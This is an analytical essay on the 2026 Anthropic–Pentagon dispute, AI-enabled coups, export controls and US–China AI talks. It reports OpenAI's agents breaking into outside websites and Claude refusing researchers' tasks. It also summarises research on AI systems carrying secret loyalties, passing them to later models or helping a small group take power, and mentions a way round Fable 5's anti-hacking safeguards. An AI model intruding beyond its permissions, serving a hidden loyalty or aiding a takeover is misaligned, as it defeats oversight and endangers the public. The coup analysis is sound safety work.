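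If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could set limits on the military than about what it should do. But a promise to obey the law rules out less than it seems to, because, as Amodei notes, the government can legally buy data that Americans have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to close that loophole.

The restrictions were fairly weak because Anthropic had only a contract to rely on. It can't see what the department asks Claude or switch off a model it has delivered. The department did have one reasonable complaint. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, and no general would want a battle to depend on that call.

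On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

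Amodei refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

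| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August | 25 September |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Anyone who might manipulate it, even without malice |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Blocked the first designation and the wider bans | Upheld the second designation, by two votes to one |

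Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, but she left the department free to choose another supplier. The appeals court didn't need to find hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency, and accepted the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Lin had considered a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but gave it little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem.

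As of December, the second designation is still in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead without Claude, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had reportedly started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

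So for now the president and the people he appoints decide how the United States uses its lead, and a developer that objects can do little more than refuse and lose the contract. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. One was OpenAI, whose Pentagon contracts contain rather similar limits, by OpenAI's account. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI adds that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater".

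Whichever company is right, a limit in one supplier's contract lasts only until the government finds another supplier that doesn't require it. There is also a good democratic objection to letting companies set the limits, because executives such as Amodei are not elected. He accepts this, and wrote in June that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. Only Congress could make a rule that binds every supplier, and both companies say they want legislation.

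### Fewer people who can refuse

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". Today, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, but a drone army might reduce that number to a handful.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build those systems could give them a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on to later models they help train. Or a small group could get sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons.

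The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person needed has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If it needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs ten, the chance is about 90 percent. Real coups can survive some refusals, because many soldiers wait to see who is winning, but needing fewer people still helps the plotters.

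A bigger lead makes the third route more dangerous. When several companies have similar models, a group that misuses one faces opponents with comparable AI, but the owners of a project that is two years ahead do not. The secrecy that keeps Chinese spies out of a laboratory also means fewer people inside it know what the best models are doing. Advocates of a lead therefore have to decide how many people should share control of it, and security is a reason to keep that number small.

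Forethought's safeguards are meant to restore the lost refusals. Developers and governments would forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and would train military systems to follow the law instead of a particular person. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most capable systems, so that no group could gain a monopoly. Amodei similarly suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. He also wants checks on AI companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example.

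Training a weapon to refuse illegal orders conflicts with the appeals court's ruling. The judges accepted that a model which might refuse a task could be a supply chain risk even if its developer meant no harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they thought Claude's training alone could constrain the department's operations. A supplier that followed Forethought's advice would be building in that ability to refuse. The department could avoid the conflict by asking for such training itself, but a government planning to break the law would not want to. An off switch held by a court looks more practical, if the judges can find out what the weapons are doing in time to use it.

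### Are democracies easier to correct?

Critics such as Current Affairs reject Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies because of what America does abroad. Elections may restrain what a government does to its voters, but the people it bombs can't vote in them. Anthropic's own terms similarly protected Americans from mass surveillance but had no comparable protection for Germans or Japanese people.

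Advocates such as Aschenbrenner reply that a flawed democracy is easier to correct than a one-party state. Amodei compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but can also attack the body.

The Anthropic dispute supports the proponents' case more than critics might expect. A judge suspended most of the government's measures within about a month. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A Chinese AI company seems very unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army and win even a partial victory.

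But correction takes time, and an AI lead may not last long. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, and the whole American lead is six to nine months by one common estimate. Courts are also most reluctant to interfere in wartime, when a government would find its advantage most useful. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation, because it did not want judges managing the department's choice of AI "during an active military conflict".

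The lawsuits were also possible only because Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, and victims of secret surveillance usually don't. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later an appeals court found it unlawful and Congress ended it. This supports the advocates' argument, but the correction was slow and depended on a person who had access to the files and objected to what he read. Democracies are easier to correct partly because insiders like Snowden can expose abuses, and there might be no such insiders if AI systems did the agency's work.

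### A lead for democracies, or for the United States?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

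The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. The company objects in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) that one narrow flaw does not justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

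One legal ground for the order was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order treated all non-Americans alike, whether they came from allied or adversary countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 two weeks later. The model went first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

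In the government's defence, it was reacting quickly to a hacking risk, and the interruption was short. But Reiners (2026) says in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that it has strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI. The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

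The order makes it hard to describe an American lead as a lead for "democracies", because allies share in it only with the US government's permission, which can be withdrawn within hours. The coalition that Amodei proposed that month doesn't resolve this, since its members would share chips freely but he doesn't promise them access to the best models. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China, but it would have to say how far ahead France or Japan would be if the United States withheld its models.

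Allies do have some bargaining power. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Dada writes that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while the United States hosts more than 75 percent, but that the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each control part of the chip supply chain. She wants such middle powers to negotiate together for access to frontier models. American export controls on China depend on several of the same countries, so they could reasonably ask for guaranteed access in return for enforcing the controls.

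## How has China responded?

Chinese officials condemn American talk of dominance in AI, but in 2026 they also reopened official discussions with Washington about AI's dangers. China's army and police have kept adopting AI, as they were doing well before Aschenbrenner or Amodei wrote about a lead over China.

### What Beijing says about an American lead

The sharpest official reaction came in September, after Amodei asked developers to slow down and Washington to keep its chip controls on China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same weekend Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale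 and threaten China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic fears that China could pose the same threat if it takes the lead in AI. Chen also worried that AI in hostile hands could endanger China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". This is much what Amodei hoped for in January, when he proposed to weaken autocracies from inside.

Much of the Chinese commentary on Anthropic is about money. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) treats the company's paper on 2028 as a lobbying document, meant to belittle Chinese developers, hold them back and win customers abroad. The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic was offering geopolitical analysts up to $295,000 a year, and that its models cost dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. But the article set aside "the merits of these proposals", so it did not respond to the evidence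 on smuggling and distillation.

Researchers at Fudan University were equally suspicious when Anthropic proposed in June that leading laboratories in several countries should be able to pause together. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they note that the company had filed to sell shares three days before the proposal and released two new models five days after it. More substantially, they object that nobody can confirm that a laboratory has stopped training, because the work happens in private data centres and increasingly on classified military networks. They add that developers would release several generations of models while diplomats negotiated.

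In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) thinks analysts in Beijing often miss how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs because they look so hard for a commercial or anti-Chinese plot. Zhang once explained Amodei's argument that democracies must dominate a technology this powerful to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. The man found it almost too simple to believe. If Beijing thinks safety is a cover for profit, an American promise to use the lead to work on safety won't reassure it much.

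Some Chinese scholars have proposed terms for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She wants the two countries to exchange accident reports and methods of testing models, but says China would not accept compliance rules that the United States defined alone. This directly conflicts with Anthropic's position that democracies should use their lead to write the rules.

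### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three stages: machines, then information networks, then "intelligentization", in which AI does more of the sensing, deciding and fighting. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2017 to speed up the third stage, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see intelligentization as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. These statements are evidence of ambition but give little indication of how well Chinese units can use AI, and no recent war has tested those units.

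Chinese diplomats meanwhile call for human control of weapons. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged governments to prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention", as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports. This position leaves room for some autonomous weapons, because a 2018 Chinese paper for UN talks counts a weapon as one only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. A swarm that chooses its own targets would fall outside that definition if it had an off switch.

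### Is China racing to build powerful AI first?

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the "AI+" initiative, promotes the use of AI in virtually every industry and part of society through 2035. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. It sets targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no date for building powerful AI.

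China's chip purchases also suggest that its government is patient. If it expected the next two years to be decisive, it would presumably want every good chip it could get. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as calling China's chipmakers "probably many years behind".

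Some evidence supports the other reading. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI+ policy also calls for more computing power, data and talent. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have recently discussed AGI in public. Their companies' models are close enough to the American ones to show that they are serious about building AGI.

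Both readings can be right, because Chinese companies are trying to build the most advanced AI while ministries push its adoption. Outsiders haven't seen the state pool the country's chips and researchers in one crash programme.

Analysts who think China puts adoption first tend to hedge. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't *yet* appear bent on superintelligence, and Mueller says its leaders *may* be content to follow. Some who disagree are more certain. When a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, said without qualification that China was racing towards AGI. I think the public evidence favours the first group, but a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and China's laboratories are good enough that Beijing could change its priorities quickly.

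### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the harm that talk of a race can do, even if nobody is racing, from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. A government that believes it is in a race starts to treat caution as delay. Its rival hears the talk and invests more in case the talk is serious, and the first government then cites that investment as proof that it was right.

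Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that Americans who insist there is one might bring it about. Such talk was already prominent. Transformer reports that the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War".

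A blog post from September suggests how this might affect one person. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which gives its models away. His argument is roughly Aschenbrenner's with the sides reversed. Zhang found the response on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. But Liu also wrote that he had "no choice" but to join the arms race because other companies would make his skills obsolete anyway, and companies would compete in that way even if nobody had ever mentioned China.

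The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's programmes came first. By 2017, police in Xinjiang were building systems to combine camera footage, biometric data and phone records. They wanted to control the region's Muslim minorities, regardless of what anyone in Washington said about AI. Beijing was also spending heavily on chips before the export controls.

That seems right about surveillance and the original decision to build a chip industry, but only partly right about the army. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania of CNAS found that Chinese military thinking on AI drew on close study of American programmes, including the third offset. So American plans for technological superiority influenced the Chinese doctrine that advocates now cite as a reason for seeking superiority, even if talk of superintelligence came too late to influence it.

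The reply also does not address Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower worry, which is about a race that China may not have joined yet. If Beijing does start a crash programme, historians will struggle to tell whether American speeches, chip controls or simply the success of American models prompted it.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed. Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 revived it, although the two sides described the results differently.

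| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no agenda given |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | People always take part in military decisions involving AI, which must not act autonomously in major operations | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

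Bessent said in May that talks might start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks, not political ones, but Xiao complains that Beijing never published an agenda, leaving Washington to propose most of the topics. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place shortly before Xi's visit in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

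The incident channel is the most practical result. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if one country's AI agents accidentally entered the other's infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Such an intrusion is easy to imagine after OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites this year, and a mistake of this kind is one way that mutual sabotage could turn into a war. The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Both sides would also have to answer calls, and China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

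Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the meeting went ahead. The presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though Trump gave no details. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day.

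The only source for the understanding on military decisions is Bessent, who described it on television the next day. No written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account doesn't mention military systems. The article also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Requiring approval for each strike would rule out many of the swarms that both armies want, while requiring it only for the operation would rule out almost nothing. The Lima statement was much narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

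Trump has since said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Does a lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic predicts that talks with China will go best when America has a large lead. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, predicts that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. Events in 2026 offer some support for both predictions.

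The May agreement came about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and an essay that week from a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited the model as an example of why AI's risks had become a global concern. Mythos Preview may have made Beijing keener to talk, but China may not have needed much persuading, since Chinese figures were asking for talks before the model appeared. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mentions a scholar who called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, who in February urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

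The US lead may have done more to bring Washington into talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. That would still be a reason to want a lead, though not the one Anthropic gives, and the effect might end if a Chinese model took first place.

Ding's prediction looks wrong if it means that China will refuse to meet. The talks went ahead even though American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation about two weeks before the September summit, and the new chip rules came just before the November one. China did suspend nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, but over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it still agreed to the Lima statement four months later.

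The controls might hurt cooperation later, when the two sides discuss something harder to agree on than a hotline. In KPBS's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while America restricts China's access to frontier compute. According to Ding, intensified controls would make it harder to get China to cooperate on devices built into chips, which governments might one day use to verify limits on AI.

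It is too early to say who is right. America's lead was only months all year, so nobody has seen what a lead of 12 to 24 months would do. Washington also tightened some controls and loosened others while the presidents bargained over tariffs, farm exports and the Strait of Hormuz, any of which could have kept Xi negotiating. Chip controls are supposed to lengthen the lead by holding China back, so the same policy creates the conditions for both predictions. They could be tested separately only if America pulled well ahead without new restrictions, or imposed restrictions that didn't lengthen its lead.

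So far neither government has given up anything important to it. Attending a meeting requires very little of China. Observers would learn far more about what persuades China if it let foreign inspectors into a data centre or reported an accident at one of its own laboratories through the new channel.
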